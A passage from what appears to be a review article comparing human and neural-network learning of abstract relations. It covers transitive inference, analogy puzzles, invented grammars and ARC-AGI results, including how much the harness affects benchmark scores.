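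However, people did no better on symmetrical boards than on their metamers, and the networks did better on rule-generated boards than on metamers when the rule produced rectangles or crosses. Three other types of network also did better on metamers overall. One was the Compositional Relational Network (CoRelNet), which passes on only comparisons between items. The items here were single tiles, but the rules concerned shapes made of many tiles, so CoRelNet may have been comparing the wrong things.

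Some networks trained only on rule-based boards did better on metamers, which they had never seen, than on new boards that followed the rule they were trained on. This is hard to explain if they had learned the rule.

The comparison with people is less clear because adults already know what a rectangle is. The experiment shows that adults use this knowledge, but not that they would have learned it from the boards the networks saw. The metamers came from a neural network, so their statistics may be particularly easy for other networks to learn. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

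### Polygons with more sides

In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) used convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The networks had already learned to recognise objects in photographs. Each new picture showed two polygons, one with a red dot inside, and the network had to decide whether the polygon with the dot had more or fewer sides than the other.

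Baker and colleagues call this a higher-order relation because the answer depends both on which polygon has more sides and on which one contains the dot. The task is less demanding than relational match-to-sample because it does not require comparing the relation in one pair with the relation in another.

The researchers trained the networks on polygons with three to five sides, then tested them on polygons with six, eight and ten sides. They also trained networks on two simpler relations and changed the shapes in a similar way at test. The table shows the more successful of two networks on each task.

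| Task | New pictures like those in training | Pictures with different shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the polygon with the dot have more sides? | 100% | 50% |
| Is the dot inside a closed outline? | 99.8% | 60% to 77% |
| Are the two shapes the same? | 82% | 50% to 58% |

On the polygons with more sides, the networks almost always answered "more", so their errors were all in that direction. This probably has to do with how few cases there were in training. Three kinds of polygon make three pairs, and the dot can be in either member, so a network needs to learn only six cases. Baker and colleagues suggest that the networks used the angles at the corners. A dot in a pentagon, with angles of 108 degrees, always meant "more", and a dot in a triangle, with angles of 60 degrees, always meant "fewer". The corners of the new polygons measured between 120 and 144 degrees, so a network that had learned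 to answer "more" for wide corners would do so every time.

Twelve people saw 150 of the training pictures, with feedback but no explanation of the categories. Most scored above 85% by the end and did equally well without feedback on the new polygons. One person did well in training but poorly on the new polygons, perhaps because they had memorised the six cases. Only six students did each of the other two tasks, five of them doing both, and they also generalised to new shapes.

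These people already understood "more", "inside" and "same" and only had to find out which idea the task was about, while the networks had to learn the relation itself. The networks' failure shows that thousands of pictures of a few shapes were not enough to teach it, but we can learn little from the comparison about how people first learn relations.

### A shape rule for new nouns

Cacioli tested whether small transformers, with 3.4 million to 25.6 million weights, can learn the overhypothesis that objects with the same name have the same shape. The networks trained on invented sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". In every sentence about blickets, the word for shape ("mundi") was the same, while the words for colour and texture varied. There were 32 nouns like "blicket", each with 12 to 16 examples.

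For familiar nouns, the trained networks always gave the right shape word a higher probability than a wrong one. For new nouns, they chose the right shape word about 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The score of 51% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the networks had never seen an example of the new noun. Someone who knows that every bag holds marbles of a single colour still can't name the colour in a bag they haven't opened. Similarly, a learner who was certain that things with the same name have the same shape would have to guess the shape of a zull if it had never seen one. The networks would therefore score at chance on this test whether or not they had learned that rule.

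A fairer test gave the networks one example, "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing", and then asked about zulls. The example improved the correct shape word's average rank from 5.65 to 4.28. But when the question was about a different new noun, the word's rank improved almost as much, to 4.33. The networks were apparently more likely to repeat a shape word they had just seen, whichever noun came with it.

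Even this test may have been unfair to the networks. They had not trained on any of the new nouns, so they represented these nouns almost identically and couldn't distinguish them well enough to give them different shapes. The toddlers Smith and colleagues taught in 2002 could presumably hear that a new name was different from the others.

Another test used sentences in which some nouns had a fixed shape and others a fixed texture, with different wording for each kind. For nouns with a fixed texture, the networks scored at least 98% when they had the wording to help them and no more than 24% when they saw only the noun. They had learned how to complete each type of sentence, but not what the nouns had in common.

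The networks did not improve with size, which Cacioli takes as a sign that larger ones would fail too. But the largest had only about eight times as many weights as the smallest, and the sentences followed a handful of templates. The training objective seems a more likely cause of the failure. A network that memorises 32 nouns and a few templates can already predict the next word about as well as possible, so learning the general rule would not improve its predictions.

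### Practising on one set and testing on another

Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, changed the objective but kept the same network and data. Their pictures showed two shapes that were either the same or different. The shapes came in ten kinds, including regular polygons, irregular polygons and arrows.

In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts a network's weights, φ, to reduce its total error across the ten kinds of shape:

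Σ Lₜ(φ)

Here Lₜ is the error on kind t. In meta-learning, the algorithm adjusts the weights that the network starts from, θ, to reduce the error that remains after a little practice:

Σ Lₜ(φₜ), where φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)

The second formula describes one training step. The gradient, ∇Lₜ(θ), shows how the error changes with each weight, and α sets the size of the step. The algorithm trains a copy of the network on four to ten labelled pictures and tests it on three others. It then changes the original network so that the next copy would do better on the test. Detecting whether the two shapes match always helps, but memorising the angle of one shape does not, because that shape may not be in the test.

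With ordinary training, the networks performed close to chance on most kinds of shape, even those they had trained on. With meta-learning on the same pictures, the deepest network made almost no mistakes on familiar kinds. The researchers then left out one kind of shape at a time during training and tested the network on it. The network scored about 95% on seven of the ten kinds, and lower on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes.

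Meta-learning clearly helped, but Gupta and colleagues may have compared it with an unusually weak baseline, since one of the networks that Baker and colleagues trained in the ordinary way reached 82% on familiar shapes. The meta-learning procedure also includes practice on labelled pictures, so the scores on new kinds of shape may reflect a little learning on the spot. Baker and colleagues' participants, by contrast, got no feedback on the new shapes. Gupta and colleagues did not test people.

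The networks in Kumar and colleagues' tile game also trained by meta-learning, but they did not learn the rules. In the main experiment, each network practised on boards made by a single rule, so it may have done well enough by using statistics about neighbouring tiles. But networks that practised on all eight rules also did better on metamers than on rule-based boards, so more varied practice was not enough. Statistics about neighbouring tiles may have helped under every rule, whereas Gupta and colleagues' ten kinds of shape had little in common except that the two shapes either matched or did not. Meta-learning may therefore produce an abstract rule only if no simpler pattern works for all the tasks.

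### One object with two successors

Peck, Lu and Rissman (2026) gave people and neural networks the same amount of exposure in *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks*. People watched 1,600 pictures of objects and pressed a key to show whether each had a "×" or a "+" on it. The objects came in pairs, and most of the pairings changed every 50 pairs, alternating between two contexts. For example, a lamp might be followed by a boat in one context and a shoe in the other. The first group of 50 people saw nothing that marked the change, so they could infer the context only from the recent pictures.

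A learner who stores one forecast per item, as in the successor representation, cannot solve this problem because the forecast for the lamp would mix the boat and the shoe. To predict correctly, the learner must also track the current context.

In the test, people saw three pairs from one context, then a lamp, and chose what came next. The hardest trials offered both the boat and the shoe as choices. People scored above chance on these trials in both contexts, although most were unaware that the objects came in pairs. A second group of 50 people saw a black or white border that showed which context applied, but did about equally well.

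Early in learning, the first group responded more slowly to objects they could have predicted from the context than to unpredictable ones. The difference had almost disappeared by the last quarter of the stream. Peck and colleagues suggest that expectations from the previous context interfered at first.

Recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one item at a time and keep a running internal state, saw the same number of objects as people did and learned to predict the next one. They received no signal about the context. The researchers tried eight settings for how widely the initial weights varied and trained 50 networks with each. With small initial weights, the networks learned the context they had seen last and mostly gave its answers in the other context too. With large initial weights, they scored around chance on the hardest trials. Only one setting in between produced networks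 that scored above chance on the hardest trials in both contexts.

The successful networks show that learning to predict the next item can be enough to discover a hidden context, without instructions or a special component for contexts. They are weaker evidence that people learn in the same way. The researchers found the successful setting by trying eight settings and comparing the results with people's scores, so the match was not predicted in advance. People also don't start from random weights, and an adult who has lived through many changes of context may expect another.

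### Number lines and chains

Researchers have compared people and networks most closely on transitive inference. The learner learns a ranking from A down to G by seeing only neighbouring pairs, and must then judge pairs such as B and E that never appeared together. These two items are related only indirectly, through C and D.

Someone who has learned a position for each item on a mental number line can work out how B and E are related by comparing their positions directly, while someone who remembers only the separate facts can go through them from B to C to D to E.

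Distance should have opposite effects on accuracy under the two methods. Suppose neighbours on the number line are one unit apart, and each remembered position has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. Suppose also that someone using the chain gets each step right 90% of the time, and guesses if any step fails. The table shows how often each method would give the correct answer.

| Steps between the two items | Number line | Chain |
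|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 95% |
| 2 | 92% | 91% |
| 3 | 98% | 86% |
| 6 | over 99% | 77% |

In most experiments, people and animals do better on pairs that are further apart, as the number line predicts. They also tend to do well on pairs that include the top or bottom item.

Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, found that a network's method depends on how it learns the order. Some of their small transformers used in-weight learning, changing their connections as they trained on one fixed order of seven images with questions only about neighbours. These transformers then answered questions about the other pairs correctly more often than chance, and did better on more distant pairs.

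Other networks had to use in-context learning, which uses examples in the current input while the connections stay fixed. The order of the images changed with every sequence. Each input listed the neighbouring pairs with their answers and ended with a question about one of those pairs. These networks learned to find the pair in the list and copy its answer. They failed on pairs that were not in the list, unless the pair included the top or bottom item. An item at the end of the order always wins or always loses, so these pairs do not require transitive inference.

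This failure was due more to the training than to in-context learning itself. Copying was enough to answer every training question correctly, so the training did not require the networks to learn anything else. When the training questions included pairs that were not neighbours, the networks learned to answer them, although distance made no difference to their accuracy. A third group first learned in-context linear regression, working out a straight-line relationship from example pairs of inputs and outputs. Without any training on rankings, these networks made transitive inferences and were more accurate on distant pairs than on close ones.

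### Why a line can form

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, offers an explanation for the number line. Suppose a network gives each item a score, and training requires only that each item score at least one point more than the item below it. Many sets of scores would meet this requirement. But networks often train with weight decay, which favours small weights, and in Singh's simplified version of the problem the smallest scores that work are evenly spaced around zero. With seven items they are

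3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −3

Nobody has taught the network that B outranks E, but their scores are already three points apart.

Singh trained one-layer transformers on neighbouring pairs from orders of 10, 15 and 20 items. With 15 items, the items' positions along the main axis of the network's internal representations correlated at 0.96 with their true ranks. Without weight decay, the items did not form a line. The positions were not evenly spaced, because the top and bottom items sat further out than the proof predicts. Singh suggests this is because each has only one neighbour, but the proof does not establish this.

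The line did not last, either. Accuracy on distant pairs rose long after the network had mastered neighbouring ones, then fell as training continued. Singh measured the line when accuracy on distant pairs was highest, so the measurement shows the network at its best.

Singh also looked for similar lines in a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Digits and words for size each fell roughly in order along an axis. Months did so less clearly, as one might expect of a cycle. But the axes for the different sets were almost at right angles, so the model did not seem to have a general axis for order that it could reuse for a new set of items.

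### When the order has an exception

A number line cannot represent an exception to a ranking, such as a weak team that always beats one of the strongest. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) analyses what happens when a learner has to remember such an exception. Suppose each of nine teams, A to I, beats the next, but F beats D. Then D beats E, E beats F and F beats D, which forms a loop.

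In the theory, the learner's answer to any question is the difference between two teams' scores, plus a correction for that particular pair if it was in training:

answer(X, Y) = score(X) − score(Y) + correction(X, Y)

The learner tries to keep both scores and corrections small, but this involves a trade-off. The table shows two extreme solutions.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
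| Smallest corrections | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Smallest scores | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

In the first row, the learner treats the teams in the loop as equal and needs only a small correction for each pair in it. All the other teams stay in order. In the second row, the scores are smaller (their squares add up to 10 instead of 28), but the scores of the top and bottom teams now overlap. G scores more than C, so the learner will wrongly predict that G beats C.

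Learners that mostly represent the two teams separately end up close to the first row. Learners that represent each pair as a whole can make corrections easily and move towards the second. A learner between these extremes can remember the exception and still rank the other teams correctly, but with less room for error than in an ordinary ranking. Penalising large weights more heavily, a common way to help networks generalise, makes errors such as G beating C more likely.

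Cheng and Lippl tested the theory by fine-tuning four language models on invented sports leagues and poker hands. The models handled ordinary rankings well. When a ranking contained an exception, they still ordered teams correctly within the top or bottom of the league, but their comparisons between the top and the bottom were unreliable, and some models got them wrong more often than not. A stronger penalty on changes to the weights pushed accuracy on the hardest of these comparisons below chance, as the theory predicted. Cheng and Lippl did not test whether people make the same mistakes. An experiment with people could use the same leagues. If people consistently believed that a team from the bottom beats one from the top, that would be hard to explain as forgetting.

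### One fact that unlocks many

*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) presents a related theory that explains why learners can know all the facts they need and still fail to combine them. In this theory, each item has a position and each relation is a shift from one position to another. "Mother" takes a person to their mother, and "brother" takes her to her brother. The learner has to discover that these two shifts add up to a third, "uncle". This link between relations applies to every family.

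Suppose the learner knows mothers and brothers in some families and uncles in others, but never all three in the same family. The facts it knows fit more than one shift for "uncle", so the learner cannot find the right one by practicing them more. One fact about an uncle in a family where the learner already knows the mother and her brother is enough to determine the shift for all the other families.

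Rydel tested an abstract version of this in 200 artificial worlds, using networks with one, two or three layers. After one linking fact and 2,000 more rounds of training, the networks got 77%, 100% and 100% of the untaught combinations right. Networks that had continued training without that fact got between 3% and 11%. The theory also predicted when each network would recover, in most cases to within a few rounds of training.

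The designer built the networks to represent relations as shifts that can be added, so they had to learn only which shifts add up to which. Rydel compares the results with human learning only in general terms. People who have learned two rankings separately can join them after seeing very little evidence of how they connect, and the theory may explain why.

### The same test for people and networks

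Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, argue that people and networks use both the number line and the chain, depending on whether the items are familiar. In their first experiment, 40 people learned the order of seven items with feedback. They then answered questions about those items with no useful information on the screen, and about new items with the facts shown.

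People were more accurate on distant pairs when the items were familiar. With new items, they were less accurate and slower on distant pairs (p < 0.001 for each effect). Response times for familiar items did not depend reliably on distance.

Transformers showed the same reversal. The researchers had first trained them to solve ranking problems by writing out intermediate steps, and then fine-tuned them on one order of seven items. Because of this training, it was expected that the networks would do worse on long chains. Large language models are a better test, since nobody had trained them specifically on this task. The researchers asked them about familiar orders, such as countries by population, and about invented people ranked by height. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with distance for the familiar orders and fell with distance for the invented ones. The models' training text probably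 included many similar puzzles, so this does not show that the chain appears without relevant experience.

A second experiment tested the two methods against each other. People read eight statements about which of two animals was heavier and answered according to those statements. For 49 people the statements agreed with the animals' real weights, and for 50 they followed a shuffled order. Accuracy rose with distance when the statements were true and fell with distance when they were shuffled. People in the first group could have answered correctly without the statements, which fits the idea that they relied on what they already knew.

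Russin and colleagues also removed each method separately from the transformers. When they erased the direction in the internal representations that encoded the familiar order, accuracy on familiar items fell sharply, but the networks could still reason about listed facts. When they instead disabled the two attention heads that contributed most to reading those facts, the networks could still answer questions about familiar items but did much worse on new ones. The same interventions had similar effects on a large language model.

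The evidence that people's brains divide the work in the same way is less direct. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex have trouble ordering names from scrambled facts. In a study of 22 people, those who took a drug that temporarily impairs explicit memory before learning a ranking did better on new pairs (p = 0.03). Russin and colleagues similarly found that disabling the heads that read the facts while their transformers learned a fixed order made the networks better at judging its untaught pairs, perhaps because they could no longer rely on the list.

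### How varied the training is

All comparisons between people and networks have the problem that people bring a lifetime of experience. Russin and colleagues could not vary that experience, so they varied the training of networks instead. They trained transformers on 100 different orders of the same items, each with its own cue. For some networks, all the orders were equally common in training. For others, the kth most common order appeared in proportion to 1/kˢ, so a larger s concentrated training on fewer orders.

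Networks that saw all the orders equally often learned to reason from the listed facts but did not memorise any one order well. Networks that saw mainly one order memorised it but did not learn to reason well from the listed facts. Networks did well on both tests when s was between 2 and 4, where the most common order makes up about 61% to 92% of the training.

Adults have probably had a similar mixture. The relative sizes of animals stay the same, while the heights of people in a puzzle change from one puzzle to the next. A network that has seen only one order, or only new ones, is therefore a poor match for an adult, and its failure on one of the two tests may reflect its training more than what it could learn. The same could be true of Cacioli's transformers, which saw only a few types of sentence, and of Baker and colleagues' networks, which saw only three kinds of polygon. Researchers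 could test this by increasing the number of nouns or shapes, while keeping the network and the total amount of training the same, and checking whether the rule starts to carry over to new items.

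## Large pretrained models compared with people

When a large pretrained language model solves a puzzle, it may be recalling the answer, because its training text is vast and researchers usually don't know what was in it.

In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, matched or beat typical people on most analogy tasks, including letter puzzles such as "If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to?" Other researchers then designed puzzles that were unlikely to be in any training text. Models did much worse on these, while people did as well as before. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) describe both results in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* and consider the reason for the drop unsettled. The models may have been unable to reason by analogy, or the unusual puzzles may have also required some other skill.

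Testing with newly invented material rules out recall of the exact answer, but not earlier practice on similar puzzles, which adults have also had. Researchers can still give people and models the same new material and compare how accurate they are, how much experience they need, and whether they retain what they learned once the examples are gone. A model could be more accurate than people after training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still retain nothing from the examples in its next conversation.

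### Presidents at chess

In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland (2025) taught 72 people and three language models rankings in which, for example, Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein, Einstein is better than Kennedy, Kennedy is better than Presley, and Presley is better than Roosevelt. Nobody knows how these five would really rank, so the models could not have learned the answer from their training data.

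The learners judged sentences about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is worse than Einstein", and were told after each one whether they were right. The two names always came in the same order, so a learner might see "Lincoln is better than Einstein" many times but never "Einstein is worse than Lincoln". People went through the eight sentences 20 times, did some arithmetic, and then judged 40 sentences covering every pair in both orders.

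The researchers fine-tuned the models (continued training them) on the new sentences, a form of in-weight learning. The table shows the models' results on each kind of test sentence.

| Test sentences | Example pair | Number | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | Lincoln, Einstein | 8 | Perfect |
| Taught pair, names reversed | Einstein, Lincoln | 8 | No better than guessing |
| One person in between | Lincoln, Kennedy | 12 | Between guessing and perfect |
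| Two people in between | Lincoln, Presley | 8 | Between guessing and perfect |
| Three people in between | Lincoln, Roosevelt | 4 | Better than with one or two in between |

Over the whole test, the models averaged 79% when Einstein ranked above Presley and 73% when Presley ranked above Einstein. People averaged 90% and 86%. Someone who remembered the eight taught sentences and guessed the rest would get 60%.

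Judging from the overall scores, the models got about three-quarters of the untaught pairs right, although they only guessed on reversed sentences. They probably learned something about each person separately, such as that Lincoln usually wins, rather than combining facts, because Han and McClelland chose the sentences so that every such combination required at least one reversal. Learning about each person separately would also explain why the models did best on the first and last people in the ranking. Similarly, some of Geerts and colleagues' small transformers got untaught pairs right only when the pairs included the top or bottom item.

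People needed ten rounds of the sentences to get 90% of them right, and fine-tuning needed 35. The fine-tuning figure depends on technical settings, such as how much each example changes the network, which the researchers chose after a brief search. They excluded 18 people who had not learned the taught sentences well enough, so the human scores describe only successful learners.

Han and McClelland also conclude that prior expectations influenced the models more than people, because only the models did significantly worse when Presley outranked Einstein. But the drops were similar, about six percentage points for the fine-tuned models and five for people. The study included 180 fine-tuning runs and 54 people, so a drop of the same size was much more likely to be significant for the models.

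### Making a ranking and using one

The same models also did the task by in-context learning, with five rounds of the taught sentences and their answers in the input. They needed only two rounds to get 90% of the taught sentences right, but they were less accurate than people on the test, even when they could reason in writing first.

After the test, 37 of the 54 people said they had mostly kept a ranking in mind while answering. They were about ten percentage points more accurate than the other 17, and faster on untaught pairs. People who remember the sentences well may find it easier to build a ranking, so the ranking may not explain the whole difference.

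When Han and McClelland then gave one of the models, Llama 3.1 70B, the ranking as a single line, its answers were almost perfect. When they gave it only the taught sentences that each question required, it did about as well as the people who had relied on separate facts. Its written reasoning was about equally long for every pair when it had the ranking, but grew longer with the distance between the two items when it had the sentences. People who use a number line and people who go through a chain of facts should differ in the same way.

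The model could therefore use a ranking but had not made one from the full list of sentences. It had little opportunity to do so because it had to answer each question as it came, whereas people had 160 learning trials to reorganise what they knew. A model told to summarise the facts before seeing any questions might have written down the ranking. All three models are also more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of how accurate current models would be.

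### What makes an object "wudsy"?

The chess task has one ranking to find, whereas learners in a 2016 task by Piantadosi and colleagues must choose among many possible rules. They see sets of one to five objects that vary in size, colour and shape, guess which ones are "wudsy", and then see the right answers. The rule might be simple, such as "blue", or combine features, such as "blue or small, but not both". It might also depend on the other objects, as in "the only medium-sized object in its set". Learners can't apply that last rule to an object on its own, because the same object can be wudsy in one set and not in another.

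Until recently, Bayesian models best predicted how people learn logically structured rules. These models start with a library of logical building blocks, such as "and", "or" and "not", and weigh the rules these can form. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) found in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* that language models match people's behaviour at least as well. The language models also seemed to infer different rules from the Bayesian models, so they were probably not doing the same calculation.

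The result weakens the claim that a network needs built-in logic to behave as people do on such tasks, since nobody had programmed "or" into these models. It is less informative about how children get logical concepts, because the models' training text used the word in far more sentences than a child hears.

### Made-up plurals and grammars

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) came closer to testing learning from exposure by adapting three older experiments for two OpenAI models, gpt-4o and o3-mini.

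In one experiment, learners saw nine invented nouns in sentences. Some formed the plural by adding "-ka", as in "mawgka", and each of the others had its own ending. The learners then gave plurals for six new nouns. A learner might adopt the overhypothesis that nouns take "-ka". The table shows how often learners used "-ka" for the new nouns.

| | Five regular nouns, four exceptions | Three regular nouns, six exceptions |
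|---|---|---|
| Share of plurals in the examples that ended in "-ka" | 76% | 59% |
| Adults | 65% | 52% |
| o3-mini | 76% | 57% |
| Children | 92% | 17% |
| gpt-4o | 42% | 5% |

Adults and o3-mini used "-ka" about as often as they had encountered it. Children mostly used it when most of the nouns were regular, and mostly avoided it otherwise. Gpt-4o's use of "-ka" also depended on how many nouns were regular, but it used "-ka" less than children did in both conditions. The two models behaved differently after reading the same sentences, so it would be misleading to say that language models in general learn such rules as adults do, or as children do. Each model's 15 runs per condition are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they used only three orders of the sentences. The researchers also set gpt-4o to give its most likely answer every time, so many of its runs were probably near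 copies of each other.

In another experiment, the words of an invented language fell into two groups. Words in the first group always followed the marker "alt", and words in the second always followed "erd", so "alt deech erd hift" was a correct sentence. People soon learned that a marker comes before each word, but took longer to learn which marker goes with which words. They learned the pairings better when there were fewer markers and each appeared more often.

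Gpt-4o made slightly fewer errors than people overall, but it made different mistakes. It never accepted an incorrect sentence, but it rejected about 40% of the correct ones. It also did not improve during the test or do better with more frequent markers. O3-mini rejected nearly everything, and in many runs it explained that a sentence had to match one of the examples it had read.

The models resembled people most closely in the third experiment, which used strings of letters such as "X X V J". A network determined which letter could follow which, and each incorrect string had one wrong letter. Both models improved with practice and did better on the simpler of two networks, as people do. But the models got feedback after every string, and a learner who tracked only pairs of adjacent letters could probably have spotted many of the errors. The experiment therefore shows little about whether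 the models learned the layout of the network.

### Ovals and hats

In one of Musker and colleagues' analogy puzzles, "square" goes with "C C C", "rectangle" with "c c c" and "circle" with "C C". The solver has to say what goes with "oval". The expected answer is "c c", because a rectangle is a stretched square and an oval is a stretched circle.

The researchers gave puzzles of this kind to 132 people, mostly university students, and to seven language models from 2024 or earlier. The best three models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the largest version of Llama 3, and none of them did significantly worse than people on the basic puzzles. But only 18 people did the basic puzzles, and the models' estimated odds of giving the expected answer were about half of people's, so a larger experiment might well have found a real gap.

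Someone could also solve the basic puzzles while ignoring the words, because "C C C, c c c, C C" suggests "c c" on its own. Musker and colleagues therefore made a version in which the words matter:

- pants: H # H
- glove: X # X
- torso: V
- foot: Z
- head: M
- shirt: V # V
- hat: ?

A shirt covers a torso, and its symbols are "V # V", the torso's V on either side of a #. A hat covers a head, whose symbol is M, so the answer is "M # M". Someone looking only at the symbols would have four reasonable answers to choose from and would be right 25% of the time. People and Claude 3 Opus gave the right answer about 70% of the time, and GPT-4 and Llama about 35%. At least one model was therefore using the relation between clothes and body parts, while the other two may have relied mostly on the symbols.

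Some other changes to the basic puzzles also hurt the models more than people. When the researchers shuffled the rows, people did just as well, but all three models did much worse. When they replaced the words with unrelated ones, such as "banana" and "fireplace", people's scores fell by about 15 percentage points and those of GPT-4 and Claude by 50 or more. Both models did well when there were no words, so they could find the pattern in the symbols but apparently could not ignore the unrelated words. An extra irrelevant row hurt people and models about equally.

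In a second set of puzzles, the symbols depended on features of the words. For example, "horse" was paired with four asterisks and "bee" with six exclamation marks, because the number of symbols matched the animal's number of legs and the type of symbol showed whether it was a mammal. The best model did at least as well as people on all of these puzzles, and better when two features mattered at once. Musker and colleagues conclude that analogy could arise from general learning as it does in such models, but that people probably do it differently.

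### Coloured grids and games without rules

The best-known tests of abstraction for current models are the ARC-AGI benchmarks, a series on which the ARC Prize foundation runs contests. In the first two, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The second grid in each pair is a transformed version of the first, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. Each puzzle therefore depends on noticing that several pairs share a relation. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the solver plays a video game without being told the rules or the goal.

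Recall is a concern here too. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on its 2025 contest, links leading models' performance to how much relevant knowledge their training covers, and warns that this allows new forms of contamination. ARC Prize therefore keeps its test puzzles hidden, and says this means nobody can memorise the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have risen quickly. The best system in the 2025 contest solved 24.0% of the hidden puzzles, according to ARC Prize. The foundation announced the next results on December 4, 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system won with 91.25%. Three other teams passed 85%. ARC Prize bars internet access during the evaluation, so contestants cannot use commercial models such as GPT or Claude.

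Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. Conclusions drawn from 2024 models about what language models cannot do may therefore be badly out of date.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives two sets of scores for the same model. Each set uses a different harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game and carries out its moves. The rows differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it moves.

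| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness using OpenAI's own features |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, the model carries only its own notes from one move to the next. The other harness also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and compresses it when the conversation gets long. The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, but the gap is large at every level.

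The model's connections are the same in both cases, so the gap comes from what it can remember of the game so far. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6. Faisal reports that later models also show it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with OpenAI's features, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

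The standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats every company's model alike. The other harness is probably fairer for comparing models with people, because people also remember what they were thinking a few moves ago.

ARC Prize also reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and kept track of play in its own shorthand. Han and McClelland's models had failed to do something similar with the chess facts, which they left as a list. The tasks are very different, but Astra's behaviour suggests that this failure was not a permanent limit of language models.

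### What the human baseline counts

Zeng and colleagues explain that the 62.7% score compares the number of actions the model took on each level with the number taken by people playing the game for the first time, so it is not the percentage of games the model finished. A model gets 100% only if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as this human baseline, and one that finished every game inefficiently would score well below that. In a separate comparison, ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

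The baseline therefore measures how much a player has to try out before understanding a game. It does not count thinking between moves, so a model can consider thousands of possibilities before acting without lowering its score. It also does not account for what players learned before the game began. The people had never seen the game, but they had experience with objects, obstacles and other games, and the models had trained on vast amounts of text and often on similar tasks.

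Some researchers have tested how far a network can get without pretraining. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The training data was about 1,000 puzzles, including the solved examples from the test puzzles. The network solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In the 2026 contest, according to Faisal, a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 87.22% on the same leaderboard with a system built on a pretrained model of 176 billion weights.

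The two systems differed in many ways, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap. But the best scores so far come from models with an enormous amount of earlier experience. Models can match people in accuracy and in the number of actions they need within a game, but they need far more experience overall.

### Looking for a rule and absorbing one

ARC is closer to tasks in which adults search for a rule than to tasks in which they learn from exposure, because a player knows there is something to work out, tests ideas and sees the results. High ARC scores therefore do not show that a model learns from exposure as people do.

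A learner can also be too accurate to resemble people. A model that counted every transition in its input exactly would estimate the transition statistics more accurately than the human participants, but it would not show their delay at the border between communities.

Language models are well suited to a test of this because they assign a probability to every possible next item, and those probabilities could serve the same purpose as people's response times. An experimenter could give a model a long random walk on Lynn and colleagues' modular graph, using invented words and no instructions, and check whether it assigns higher probability to steps within a community than to steps between communities. The experimenter could then replace all the words and compare how quickly the model learns a network with the same layout and one with a different layout. People could do the same task, which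 would allow a comparison of both errors and transfer to new items.

### Notes and connections

In-context learning lasts only as long as the examples, or some record of them, remain in the input, so a model whose input was cleared between the two networks would keep nothing from the first. People don't need to keep the examples in front of them. Some of Garber and Fiser's participants learned pairs of shapes on one day and used what the pairs had in common to learn new pairs the next.

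Frieder's system gets around this by writing files while it plays an ARC-AGI-3 game. It records the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out, and short programs it may need again. The files remain available when the model's input fills up and the system starts a new one. Playing the test games does not change the network's connections, although some versions of the network had earlier training by reinforcement learning.

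Fine-tuning changes a model's connections, so what the model learns remains after the examples are gone. But in the chess experiment fine-tuning was slow, and the models could not even reverse the sentences they had learned perfectly. In-context learning was fast and more flexible but did not change the network. Han and McClelland suggest that human learning may be more like a system that stores memories separately, retrieves the relevant ones and reasons about them. If so, a model that can save and consult files might be closer to a person than a fine-tuned model is.

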